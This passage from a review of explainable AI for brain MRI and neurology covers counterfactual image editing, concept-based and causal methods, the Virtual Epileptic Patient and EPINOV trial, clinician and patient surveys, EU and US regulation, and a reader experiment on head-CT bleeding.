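*ICAM-reg* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2021) presents a network that both classifies a scan and produces the edited version. It turns each scan into two compact codes. The content code should hold what the classes have in common, such as the general shape of the brain, and the attribute code should hold what separates them. To enforce this, a helper network is trained to predict the class from the content code, and training removes from that code whatever makes the prediction possible. The classifier receives only the attribute code, so information about the class has to go there.

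A generator rebuilds the scan from the two codes. To make an old brain look young, the program keeps the content code and draws random attribute codes until the classifier labels one of them "young". It passes both codes to the generator and subtracts:

map = edited scan − original scan

A penalty on the size of the map discourages unnecessary changes. Another helper network learns to tell edited scans from real ones, which pushes the generator to produce realistic scans. Repeating the random draw gives an average map and a measure of how much the maps vary.

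Bass and colleagues checked whether the edits changed the class by training a separate classifier on UK Biobank scans of people aged 45 to 60 and 70 to 80. It classified as young 94 per cent of the real young brains and 82 per cent of the old brains that the network had edited to look young. For VA-GAN, an earlier generator that changes mostly brightness, the second figure was 12 per cent.

They also compared the maps with real changes in patients' brains. In the ADNI study, 61 test participants were scanned before and after their mild cognitive impairment turned into Alzheimer's disease. Subtracting one scan from the other shows what changed in that person's brain. The table gives the correlation between this change and each method's map for the edit from Alzheimer's disease to mild impairment, ignoring the signs of the values.

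| Method | Correlation with real change |
|---|---|
| ICAM, the version without regression | 0.68 |
| ICAM-reg | 0.66 |
| VA-GAN | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 |
| Occlusion | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 |

This is better evidence than agreement with a textbook, because the reference comes from the same patient. But it tests whether a map resembles the disease, and a classifier may need only some of the disease's effects to make its prediction. Guided backpropagation scored higher than integrated gradients even though its maps do not depend on the network's higher layers, so a good score does not prove that a map is faithful to the classifier. VA-GAN almost matched ICAM-reg on this measure, but its edits rarely changed the class in the ageing experiment.

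The method is most useful when a prediction looks wrong. ICAM-reg also estimates age, with an average error of 2.2 years, and it estimated one 47-year-old to be 49 and another to be 56. Editing one scan into the other showed that the person estimated to be 56 had larger ventricles, a smaller hippocampus and a thinner cortex, all of which a neurologist could measure. The maps were noisier for newborns, for whom the researchers had only 699 scans.

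### Editing functional recordings

ICAM-reg explains the classifier inside it, but a hospital may want to explain one that it already has. Bedel and Çukur (2023), in *DreaMR*, do this for functional MRI with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from real recordings. DreaMR first adds noise to a person's recording:

noisy recording = α × original + σ × noise

The noise hides detail but leaves a trace of the original. The network then removes the noise in steps, and at intervals the program nudges the recording in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the other label:

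nudge ∝ ∂ log p(other label | recording) / ∂ recording

The edited recording should look real and resemble the original, but the classifier should give it a different label. The diffusion model uses only the classifier's gradient, so it can explain different classifiers without retraining. Diffusion models are usually slow, but Bedel and Çukur divided the process among four networks and trained each to take larger steps, which cut the total from 1,024 steps to 8.

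DreaMR was compared with five other methods on classifiers that predicted a person's sex or the task they were doing in the scanner. The table shows the results for DreaMR and the three strongest other methods on sex classification in a data set of 1,093 resting-state recordings. Distance measures how far the edited recording is from the original. The realism score compares the statistics of edited and real recordings, and a lower score is better.

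| Method | Distance | Features changed | Realism score | Seconds per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreaMR | 38.4 | 10.4% | 22.4 | 2.7 |
| LatentShift | 45.3 | 13.0% | 34.9 | 1.0 |
| DiME | 65.2 | 20.2% | 37.5 | 22.1 |
| CAG | 120.6 | 34.1% | 27.3 | 0.1 |

DreaMR made the smallest and most realistic edits in all three data sets, but none of these measures compares the edits with a known answer. Bedel and Çukur came closer to such a comparison by training a simple classifier on the counterfactual recordings and testing it on the real ones. With DreaMR's recordings, the classifier was right for 74 per cent of people in the table's data set, 86 per cent of recordings in the task data and 69 per cent of people watching films. The best rival method scored only 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower.

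Sex and task are much easier to verify than a psychiatric diagnosis. If a depression classifier relied on head movement, a faithful counterfactual would add or remove traces of movement and would still look realistic.

Many classifiers use a table of correlations between brain regions instead of the recording itself, and such tables are awkward to edit. *Brain-Atlas-Guided Generative Counterfactual Attention for Explainable Cognitive Decline Diagnosis Using Multimodal Connectomes* (2026) points out that they must be symmetric and keep their network structure. The entries also constrain one another: if regions A and B correlate at 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C cannot be lower than 0.62. A program that set it to zero to flip a diagnosis would create a table that no recording could produce.

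### Changing only the shape of the brain

A voxel can get darker because the tissue has changed or because a boundary has moved. *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers* (Arudkar, Evans and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by restricting the generator to stretching and squeezing the scan. The generator predicts how far each voxel should move, under rules that prevent tissue from tearing or folding over itself. A doctor can then read the edit as growth or shrinkage.

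The first test used an invented disease. Scans from half the participants were given one of two artificial deformations, in the cerebellum or the right ventricle, and a classifier learned to detect them with 99.8 per cent accuracy. The generator's average edits marked the deformed regions. Integrated gradients also marked unaltered areas, though these are not necessarily errors, because the classifier may have used them to judge the overall anatomy. When the generator made healthy brains look ill, it added only one of the two deformations, since one was enough to change the label, so a doctor who saw only those edits would not have learned of the other.

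On a real classifier for Parkinson's disease with 78 per cent accuracy, the edits changed the label for every test scan. Edits confined to the part of the brain that contains the midbrain were enough to change it in 93 per cent of healthy people and 99 per cent of patients. No single part was necessary, because the label almost always changed even when any one part was left unedited. Testing sufficiency and necessity separately would improve most studies of heatmaps.

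It is less clear what the classifier had learned about Parkinson's disease. The generator enlarged the brainstem to make a healthy person look ill and shrank it to make a patient look healthy. Arudkar and colleagues interpret these edits as shrinkage of the brainstem, a known sign of the disease, but that would require the opposite changes. All the patients came from one study, but only about one in six of the healthy people used for training did. A classifier that recognised only the study would label about 72 per cent of the test participants correctly. The enlarged brainstem may therefore reflect a difference between the studies' scanners or procedures, and the edits could accurately show that the classifier relied on this difference instead of on signs of the disease.

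For comparison, the researchers trained a second generator that could change the brightness of any voxel. It flipped at least 98.5 per cent of labels with changes that were, on average, about one-sixteenth as large as the first generator's. The smallest edit that flips a classifier's label is thus not always a change that a brain could undergo, so researchers have to decide how much larger an edit they will accept to make it anatomically plausible.

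### Realistic images that are causally wrong

Realism may not be a reliable safeguard, although Bedel and Çukur, for example, take a good realism score as a sign that the interpretation is plausible. Li and colleagues tested this idea directly by asking three experts, each with more than 20 years' experience of reading MRI, to sort 50 real scans from 50 made by their generator. The experts were right 46 per cent of the time, slightly less often than chance.

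The team then used the generator to study alcohol use disorder. In real scans of 222 people with the disorder and 199 without it, the volumes of five of six brain regions differed between the groups. The full method follows the three causal steps. It calculates how each region's volume would change with the diagnosis, redraws the region's outline to match, and generates a scan that fits the outline. When Li and colleagues used it to simulate the disorder in healthy people's scans and compared the results with the originals, all five differences appeared. A version built on the same image generator but given only the diagnosis, without the outlines, produced none of them.

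Even the full method reproduces a difference between groups, which may not be an effect of alcohol. Li and colleagues assumed that the diagnosis changes the volumes and estimated the size of the change from other participants in the same study. If people with smaller frontal lobes were more likely to start drinking heavily, the method would still present the small lobes as a result of the drinking. As a stronger check, the team used scans over time, changing only the age in a person's first scan and comparing the predicted ventricles with those in that person's later scans. The average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for two other generators.

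Editing one brain region can also change others. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six generators could change the volume of one region and leave the rest alone. All six changed the target reasonably well but also disturbed other regions. Enlarging the frontal lobe, for instance, also altered the parietal lobe and the ventricles. If such an edit changes the diagnosis, it is impossible to tell which alteration was responsible, so the edit fails the requirement that an intervention act only through the variable of interest. The generator that changed target volumes most accurately also produced blurred brain images.

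Common tests would not detect these problems. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) evaluates edits to 560 brain scans by whether the label changes and whether the new image stays close to the old one. The scan (2, 3) passes both tests. This is acceptable if the aim is to explain a classifier.

Such an edit becomes a problem when researchers present it as advice. *LLM-based feature selection and counterfactual explanations applied to functional connectivity analysis*, a 2026 study of schizophrenia, searches for changes in brain connections that would make a classifier label a patient as healthy. It interprets these changes to mean that the patient's condition would be closer to that of healthy people if the connections were normal, and uses a language model to turn them into "action recommendations". In the two-region example, the same procedure would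 produce advice that the patient raise the activity of a healthy region.

### Interventions inside the network

Editing a scan leaves open how the network gets from the image to the label. Researchers may want to know whether it has learned something a neurologist would recognise, such as wide ventricles, although nobody gave it that measurement. In 2018 the computer scientist Been Kim and colleagues proposed a way to find out, called testing with concept activation vectors:

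1. Collect scans with wide ventricles and scans without them.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity h of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. Its weights v give the direction of the concept.
4. For each patient, calculate how the diagnostic score would respond if the layer's activity moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = v · ∂f/∂h

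The result is the share of patients with a positive sensitivity. If the share is 90 per cent, a small move towards "wide ventricles" would raise the score for Alzheimer's disease in nine patients out of ten. Researchers repeat the procedure with random sets of scans to see how often a similar figure arises by chance.

The direction v consists of the weights of a linear classifier, so it has the same suppressor problem. If a layer simply copied the two regions of the example, the direction for "disease" would be (1, −1) instead of the activation pattern (1, 0). The choice of scans also matters, because people with wide ventricles tend to be older. Unless the two sets of scans match in age, the test may measure the effect of ageing.

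A more direct method sets an internal feature to a chosen value and recomputes the network's output. Researchers can switch the feature off or replace its value with the one from a healthy person's scan. If replacing one feature lowers the predicted probability that a patient has Alzheimer's disease from 80 to 35 per cent, while replacing any other feature leaves it unchanged, the output for that patient depends on that feature. As with occlusion, the test can miss information that the network stores in two places, and the altered activity may be a combination that no real scan would produce.

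The feature also needs a meaning, and a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites the activity of a layer as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time:

h ≈ W a + b

Here a lists the strengths of the features, each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is a constant. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Alzheimer's disease, though in a language model that classifies people from clinical data instead of scans. The model classified 72 per cent of people correctly. The researchers combined six ways of scoring the features, including switching them off, and trained another network to produce a single explanation from the results. When that network used the sparse features, the score for patients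 fell from 5.1 to 1.6 on a measure of how much explanations change when the input changes slightly.

This improvement is hard to interpret because the sparse features made no difference for an ordinary attribution method (5.6 with or without them), and the network that did better was trained on an objective that included the stability measure. Stability is also a weak test, as the maps of brain tumours showed.

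Using ICAM-reg on brain scans, Bass and colleagues gradually changed the attribute code from one person's value to another's while keeping the content code fixed. The estimated age and the edited scan both changed smoothly. This shows that the attribute code controls both the estimate and the image, but not that any single number in it represents a feature such as ventricle size.

### Simulated surgery in epilepsy

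Epilepsy is the disorder in which researchers have gone furthest towards testing causes in the brain itself. Up to a third of people with epilepsy still have seizures after trying two suitable drugs. If the seizures start in one area, surgeons may be able to remove it. According to Practical Neurology's *Innovations in Less-Invasive Epilepsy Surgery*, open surgery ends seizures long term in just over 50 to 80 per cent of well-selected patients.

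Finding the right area to remove is difficult. Suppose region A starts every seizure and region B joins in only because A drives it. A recording shows strong activity in both, and a heatmap could mark both, but removing B would not stop the seizures. The Virtual Epileptic Patient, a model developed by Huifang Wang, Viktor Jirsa and colleagues in Marseille, is designed to distinguish the two. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, a 2026 review, describes how it works. Structural MRI is used to divide the patient's brain into regions, and diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, is used to estimate the connections between them. Each region follows the same equations, which let it switch between normal and seizure activity. A program uses Bayes' rule, as in dynamic causal modelling, to find how excitable each region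 must be to explain seizures recorded through electrodes in the patient's brain. Researchers can then delete a region from the model and see whether the simulated seizures stop.

The team tested the model on 53 past patients. Of the regions it marked as the source of seizures, 60 per cent were in the area clinicians had identified. The outcome of surgery is a better standard, since the clinicians may have been wrong. Of the 53 patients, 25 had an operation. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that about 41 per cent of the regions the model marked counted as false positives in patients who still had seizures afterwards, a larger share than in patients whose seizures had stopped. The share may be higher because the surgeons left in place tissue that the model had correctly marked. But patients whose operations failed may also have more complicated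 epilepsy, which could make the model less accurate.

A model that fits past seizures could still mispredict the effects of an intervention, so it helps to test its predictions against real interventions. Doctors sometimes trigger a seizure on purpose by passing a small current through the electrodes. *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort* (2025) extends the Marseille model to such seizures and measures how closely recordings from 30 patients match their simulated copies. Doctors can also use the electrodes to heat and destroy small amounts of tissue. *Predicting radiofrequency thermocoagulation surgical outcomes in refractory focal epilepsy patients* fitted a related model to recordings from 12 people who had this treatment. The contrast in parameters between the supposed source of the seizures and other areas differed between patients with good and poor outcomes. The paper notes a risk of overfitting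 with so few patients.

Network measures may be useful in practice even when the details of a model are uncertain. *Integrating polyspikes and excitability markers for epileptic network identification*, a 2026 review, cites work in which such measures predicted the outcome of surgery and stimulation more accurately than the location of seizure onset alone.

### The EPINOV trial

The French trial EPINOV is testing whether the Virtual Epileptic Patient improves epilepsy surgery. According to Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP*, the trial randomly assigned 356 patients aged 12 to 65 at eleven centres to two groups. Surgeons planned the operation with the model's results in one group and without them in the other, and everyone knew which group each patient was in.

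The trial's main question is still unanswered. Jirsa told MedicalExpo that recruitment and treatment were complete, but that the team had to wait a year after surgery to see which patients were free of seizures. EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for brain science, has reported first insights and two case studies. In one, the simulation suggested that removing less tissue would have been enough, but this cannot be tested in that patient because the tissue has already been removed. In September 2026, the review *Multimodal artificial intelligence in epilepsy* still described the model as being validated in prospective trials.

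The trial's results will show the effect of giving surgeons the model. This is what a hospital needs to know, and random assignment makes the answer much more trustworthy than a comparison with past patients. But the results will not by themselves show whether the model finds the cause of seizures. Surgeons could ignore a correct model, or plan more carefully simply because they had a second opinion. The size of the trial also limits what it can detect. If the groups are equal in size and about half of the patients in each become free of seizures, chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points.

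For an individual patient, surgery gives the most direct evidence of which tissue the seizures depend on. If seizures stop after surgeons remove a region, it was probably necessary for them, though a smaller operation might have worked as well. If seizures continue, the removed region was not their only source.

### Stimulation in psychiatry

Psychiatrists can also intervene on the brain, for example with magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex, an established treatment for depression. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroscience*, Fellous, Sapiro and colleagues (2019) proposed using this and other forms of stimulation to test explanations. An algorithm would identify a pattern of brain activity linked to a symptom and suggest how to change it. A device would then stimulate the brain to make that change, and researchers would record whether the pattern and the symptom changed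 as predicted.

This would turn a classifier's explanation into a testable claim about the illness. Fellous and colleagues proposed it as a research programme, and they acknowledged that for most psychiatric disorders nobody knows how to detect the abnormal activity. They also warned that knowing how neurons influence one another is not the same as understanding behaviour.

The outcome is also harder to measure in depression than in epilepsy. Seizures can be recorded, but improvement in depression is judged mainly from what patients report, which depends partly on what they expect. A fair test would therefore need sham stimulation, in which the device clicks and taps but hardly affects the brain. It would also need to stimulate a region that the classifier ignored, because if that worked equally well, the explanation would not have improved the choice of target.

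## What clinicians, patients and regulators ask for

Researchers have also asked doctors and patients what they want to know about an AI diagnosis. Most of these interviews and surveys had no more than a few dozen participants, and few concerned brain scans. Only an experiment can show whether giving people the information they ask for would make their decisions more accurate.

### Four explanations of a dementia diagnosis

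Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, asked two neurologists from a memory clinic and four radiologists to judge several explanations of the same case. They held four sessions in February and March 2025, each lasting about 60 to 90 minutes. Their convolutional network classified structural MRI scans as healthy, Alzheimer's disease (including mild memory impairment) or frontotemporal dementia. The team made heatmaps with LRP and also compared the volume and thickness of each brain region with the values expected in healthy people of the same age, sex and brain size.

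| Explanation | What it contained | What the doctors said |
|---|---|---|
| Group summary | Whether the person resembled a group that stayed stable or one that declined | Neurologists found it useful for talking to colleagues and perhaps for choosing patients for drug trials |
| Example cases | Memory-test scores of the ten most similar people over up to six years | Neurologists thought it could help them encourage patients to exercise or stop smoking, but feared it would alarm some |
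| Text | Regions where volume, thickness and the heatmap score were all abnormal | Radiologists preferred it because they write their own reports region by region |
| Heatmap | A score for each point of the scan | Radiologists found it of little use because it did not describe the state of each region |

The neurologists wanted only three to five key facts at a time. They also wanted to know how certain the system was and how likely each of several diseases was. The radiologists wanted explanations that followed the diagnostic guidelines of the German Society for Neurology. Both groups wanted the system to consider earlier scans and other conditions that could affect the result, such as depression or small bleeds.

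The explanations these doctors liked mostly describe the patient rather than the network. The example cases give a forecast based on similar people, and the measured volumes would be the same whichever classifier the hospital used. In Hatherley and colleagues' terms, the doctors wanted a justification of the diagnosis more than an explanation of the output. That is reasonable, but such a justification may not reveal that the network relies on a shortcut. The LRP score is the only part of the text that depends on the network, and mixed-rule versions of LRP often marked the wrong regions in tests on UK Biobank scans.

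The group summary could also mislead a patient. Singh and colleagues called the declining group "converters", and a patient who heard only that name could easily overestimate the danger. Only about 10 per cent of the group's members moved to a worse stage each year, and 219 of the 1,318 had normal cognition at the start.

### Surveys with few doctors and leading questions

In *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, Hafeez, Memon and colleagues (2025) asked seven doctors, whose specialties included neurology, radiology and cardiology, whether AI could help them reach a diagnosis from medical images. They also asked whether adding explainability to black-box models would "build your confidence and make you feel more comfortable in using such systems". Before answering, the doctors read a short account of the black-box problem and saw heatmaps of a brain tumour.

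Hafeez and colleagues conclude that explainability will "surely" increase doctors' confidence. But their paper prints the seven doctors' answers in full, and only two doctors clearly agreed. One wanted AI to explain a scan as a professor would to trainees, by showing how a feature of a brain mass indicates a certain tumour. The other expected to feel more comfortable but would still rely on clinical expertise. A third doctor said no, doubting that AI could give enough reason to support a diagnosis. The other four discussed the value of AI in general, or the data it would need, without directly answering the question about explanations.

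The question was also leading, because it listed two benefits of explanations and no drawbacks, and it came after a briefing that presented explanations as the remedy for black boxes. A more neutral question would have been what information the doctors would need before acting on an AI diagnosis, with "none" and "results from a trial" among the possible answers.

The same problem affects a survey that Hafeez and colleagues describe, in which ten doctors rated a brain tumour classifier. The statements they rated included "The system is trustworthy in terms of diagnosis of brain tumors" and others equally favourable. People tend to agree with statements put to them, so the average rating of more than 4.5 out of 5 is hard to interpret.

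For Alzheimer's disease, Al-bakri, Wan Bejuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease*, report a "100% trust score" from five doctors. They calculated it as follows:

trust score = doctors who trust the model / all doctors × 100

One of the five doctors trusted the model fully, which would give a score of 20 per cent if only full trust counted. The other four trusted it conditionally, meaning they understood the diagnosis but wanted further clarification. One of the five rated their confidence in explainable AI as "Neutral".

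Even a unanimous answer from five people is weak evidence. If only 55 per cent of all Alzheimer's specialists trusted a system, five chosen at random would all trust it about one time in twenty. These five were not chosen at random, because the study depended on experienced doctors who were available and willing to take part. Al-bakri and colleagues call it a pilot and advise caution because of the small sample.

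The doctors also approved of the heatmaps because they highlighted the ventricles, as expected in Alzheimer's disease. However, the network received only the middle slice of each scan, which the researchers had chosen because it shows the ventricles clearly. The doctors' approval therefore shows that the heatmaps were plausible, but not that the diagnosis depended on the ventricles, especially since the model also received scores from two standard dementia assessments.

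The doctors preferred a combination of SHAP scores for the clinical data, a Grad-CAM heatmap and written text to either SHAP or Grad-CAM alone. The written text may account for much of this preference. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports that, in experiments, members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted explanations from a simpler method based on occlusion more than those from SHAP. But occlusion beat a SHAP chart only when it was presented as text. The radiologists in the dementia study may likewise have preferred the written report for its format. To find out, researchers would have to describe the heatmap in words, for example "the network relied most on the left temporal lobe", and compare that description with the heatmap itself.

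### Disagreement, action and liability

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) combined 44 interview and focus-group studies from all areas of medicine, with 689 interviewees and 402 focus-group participants. Clinicians wanted explanations most when the AI disagreed with them. In one of the studies, a doctor complained that an AI tool had marked tissue that "looks just like the tissue over here, which is perfectly normal". The tool marked a location without showing what was wrong there, the same weakness that Rudin found in heatmaps of photographs.

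Only one of the 44 studies was about AI for stroke. In it, Jussupow and colleagues interviewed and observed 14 radiologists at a German hospital that already used such a system. Some radiologists examined the AI's result whether or not it matched their own, others valued it when it confirmed their view, and a third group saw no benefit. Several felt more confident when the system agreed with them, even when they were short of sleep.

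Clinicians who ask for a network's reasons only when they disagree with it save time, but they don't examine the mistakes they share with it. If a neurologist and a network both mistake frontotemporal dementia for Alzheimer's disease, nothing prompts the neurologist to look at the explanation. The danger is greater in psychiatry, where networks tend to reproduce clinicians' errors.

Some participants doubted that explanations matter so much. A researcher in a study of rare diseases described clinicians as "black boxes too", because they can hardly explain their own diagnoses. A pathologist in another study made a similar point: "We work in a complete black box; they don't question us." This is a fair objection to demanding more of AI than of doctors, although a colleague can ask a pathologist follow-up questions and look at the same slide, and the pathologist is responsible for the answer.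 Other participants cared more about testing than explanation, and one doctor said that a good randomised trial would be enough, which is close to London's position.

The synthesis is much larger than the surveys on brain scans, but many of its participants were discussing hypothetical systems. The interviews show the range of opinions, but not how common each one is. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a user study from July 2026, still identifies a gap in knowledge about which types of explanation clinicians value most.

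Doctors and nurses sometimes prefer explanations that match what they already think. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews in which seven participants wanted explanations to fit their mental model of the case. A senior doctor in neonatal care favoured one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Four participants saw value in plausible explanations that could reinforce or challenge their view. A developer who followed only the more common preference would choose heatmaps for plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model.

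*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians asked less about the model than about how to act on its output within their normal routine, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians largely left it to institutions to decide whether a system could be trusted, but they reported little legal or organisational support when the system was uncertain or wrong.

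*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), based on interviews with ten physicians, recommends that the AI's advice come with information that helps doctors manage legal risk, including how their notes or an audit of the system might be used in a court case. A neurologist who overrules a classifier may therefore want a record of what it showed at the time, as well as a reason for its output.

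### What patients ask for

Patients' concerns are clearest in a study of Parkinson's disease. For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, Alves, Alhussein and colleagues (2025) held four online workshops with 11 patients, 6 health professionals (two general physicians, two neurologists and two movement disorder specialists), 3 AI specialists and a bioethicist. The workshops were about a planned system that would use data from phones and smartwatches, not brain scans, to estimate a person's risk and predict the course of the disease.

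The patients wanted secure data, accurate results and a health professional supervising the system. One said that a trustworthy system should give similar answers if asked the same question twice. Another feared that telling someone they had a 75 per cent chance of Parkinson's disease could be disastrous. A doctor questioned the point of giving such news when nobody could change the outcome. For these participants, a good explanation included what the result meant for the patient's life and whether anything could be done.

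The doctors wanted standard figures and graphics, so that people outside neurology would not have to learn a new format for each system. One compared AI to an MRI or CT machine, since in both cases the doctor is responsible for interpreting the result.

Alves and colleagues identified five themes, including trust, transparency, bias and human oversight. The researchers had put most of these topics on the agenda, so patients might not have raised them unprompted. Participants needed good English and a basic understanding of AI, and the team recruited patients through the contacts of a project member with the disease. People with little interest in technology may have different concerns.

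A November 2026 Gallup poll found that patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than health professionals assumed, but that their comfort depended on a human overseeing the AI (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*).

Patients and doctors may also prefer different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations of clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result.

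Counterfactual images of the brain may still not serve patients well. The study measured satisfaction rather than understanding, and real patients may react differently from people imagining an illness. Patients might also mistake such an image for advice.

### Psychiatrists are largely missing

There is very little direct evidence of what psychiatrists want. None of the 44 studies that Kuo and colleagues combined was devoted to psychiatry, and the people interviewed in the studies of brain disorders were neurologists, radiologists and other physicians. Psychiatric illness came up mainly as a complication. For example, one doctor in the Alzheimer's survey warned that people with depression can also do badly on cognitive tests.

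Psychiatrists may not want the same explanations as neurologists and radiologists, since a list of abnormal regions would tell a psychiatrist little about one patient. Example cases might be more useful, because a psychiatrist could learn how similar patients responded to a drug without knowing the biological cause. To find out, researchers would need to ask psychiatrists about real cases, including some in which the classifier's result conflicted with the interview.

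### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law and its AI Act impose a narrower duty to explain AI than research papers often describe. Singh and colleagues write that both laws require AI systems to explain their decisions. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* makes a similar claim about the AI Act, covering every AI system in clinical practice.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An introductory passage also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but such passages are not binding.

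If a neurologist examines the patient, considers the classifier's output and makes the diagnosis, the decision is usually not fully automated. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, the rule on automated decisions might still apply to a hospital where a doctor signs off every output without checking it.

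In February 2025, the court clarified what people can ask for, in a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The company had to explain, in an understandable form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A mathematical formula was not enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation is simple to give for income or debt but much harder for the voxels of a brain scan.

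The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most AI-based diagnostic devices in its high-risk category. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", features that help explain an output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and overrule it. Neither article prescribes heatmaps or any other explanation method.

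These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally set August 2027 as their start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. But it covers only a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients but not diagnostic devices in general. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, says that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. A hospital could therefore give a patient a technically correct explanation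 that the patient cannot use.

### What American law requires

A US law of December 2016 exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. This gives developers something close to a legal reward for making their software explainable. A program that combined a patient's age and memory score using a published formula might qualify for the exemption.

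A brain-scan classifier cannot qualify for the US exemption from device regulation for decision-support software, however good its explanations, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026, but the exclusion is part of the law. The FDA therefore assesses such a classifier as a device, mainly on evidence of its safety and effectiveness. No general rule requires the maker to give a reason for each output.

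A separate US federal rule, effective from January 2025, required makers of certified health-record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including how the tools were trained and tested. This information covered each tool as a whole, not the reasons for an individual patient's result. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement.

The table sets out what each group asks for, or what the law asks for on its behalf.

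| User | Decision | Explanation asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | What to write in the report | Text that names abnormal regions and follows diagnostic guidelines |
| Neurologist | Which disease the patient has | A few key facts, the probability of each disease and a measure of certainty |
| Neurologist advising a patient | What to say about the future | The course of similar patients, with its uncertainty |
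| Doctor who disagrees with the AI | Whether to reconsider the diagnosis | Reasons for this output and, for some, evidence from trials |
| Doctor concerned about liability | Whether to follow the advice and what to record | Information about legal risk and records |
| Patient | Whether to accept the result and what to do next | A doctor's account of what it means, and possibly what would have changed it |
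| Psychiatrist | Diagnosis or choice of treatment | Largely unknown |
| EU regulator | Whether a device meets the AI Act, once its duties apply | Information that lets users interpret the output and overrule it |
| US regulator | Whether a device may be sold | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, with no set form of explanation |

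## Reader experiments that measure the effect of explanations

Reader experiments test whether explanations improve diagnosis, since a doctor may like an explanation without diagnosing any better because of it. Clinicians diagnose cases with and without help, and researchers count their errors. To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment needs three conditions: no AI, the AI's answer alone, and the answer with the explanation. Clinicians can err by following incorrect advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance).

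### Bleeding on head CT

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 50 radiologists and 75 novices (medical trainees and physicians from other specialties) from ten countries. Each participant reviewed 50 cases, each with a head CT and some patient information, and decided whether there was bleeding inside the skull. They judged every case three times in separate sessions: once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI advice was correct in 80 per cent of cases.

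*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results of the trial, which was published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. When the annotated advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who diagnoses 80 per cent of cases correctly without AI would therefore diagnose about 88 per cent correctly with such advice. Readers' confidence also rose. Reading time fell by 1.8 seconds per scan, but this could be due to chance.

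These figures do not show what the annotations added, because the readers also received the correct answer. The comparison with plain predictions is more informative. Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding. Participants, especially novices, also rated it as more useful than plain advice. The participants' average age was 28.5, so few of the radiologists can have had long careers, and more experienced ones might gain less.

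Under-reliance harmed performance more than over-reliance did. Readers tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain and most needed it.

### What the annotations explain

It matters whether a classifier produced the annotations or a person placed them on the bleed. Gaube and colleagues call them only "annotations". The round figure of 80 per cent suggests that the researchers chose the advice for each case instead of using a classifier's output. In an earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube's team labelled advice as coming from either an AI system or a human radiologist. An annotation that can carry either label does not explain how a particular network works.

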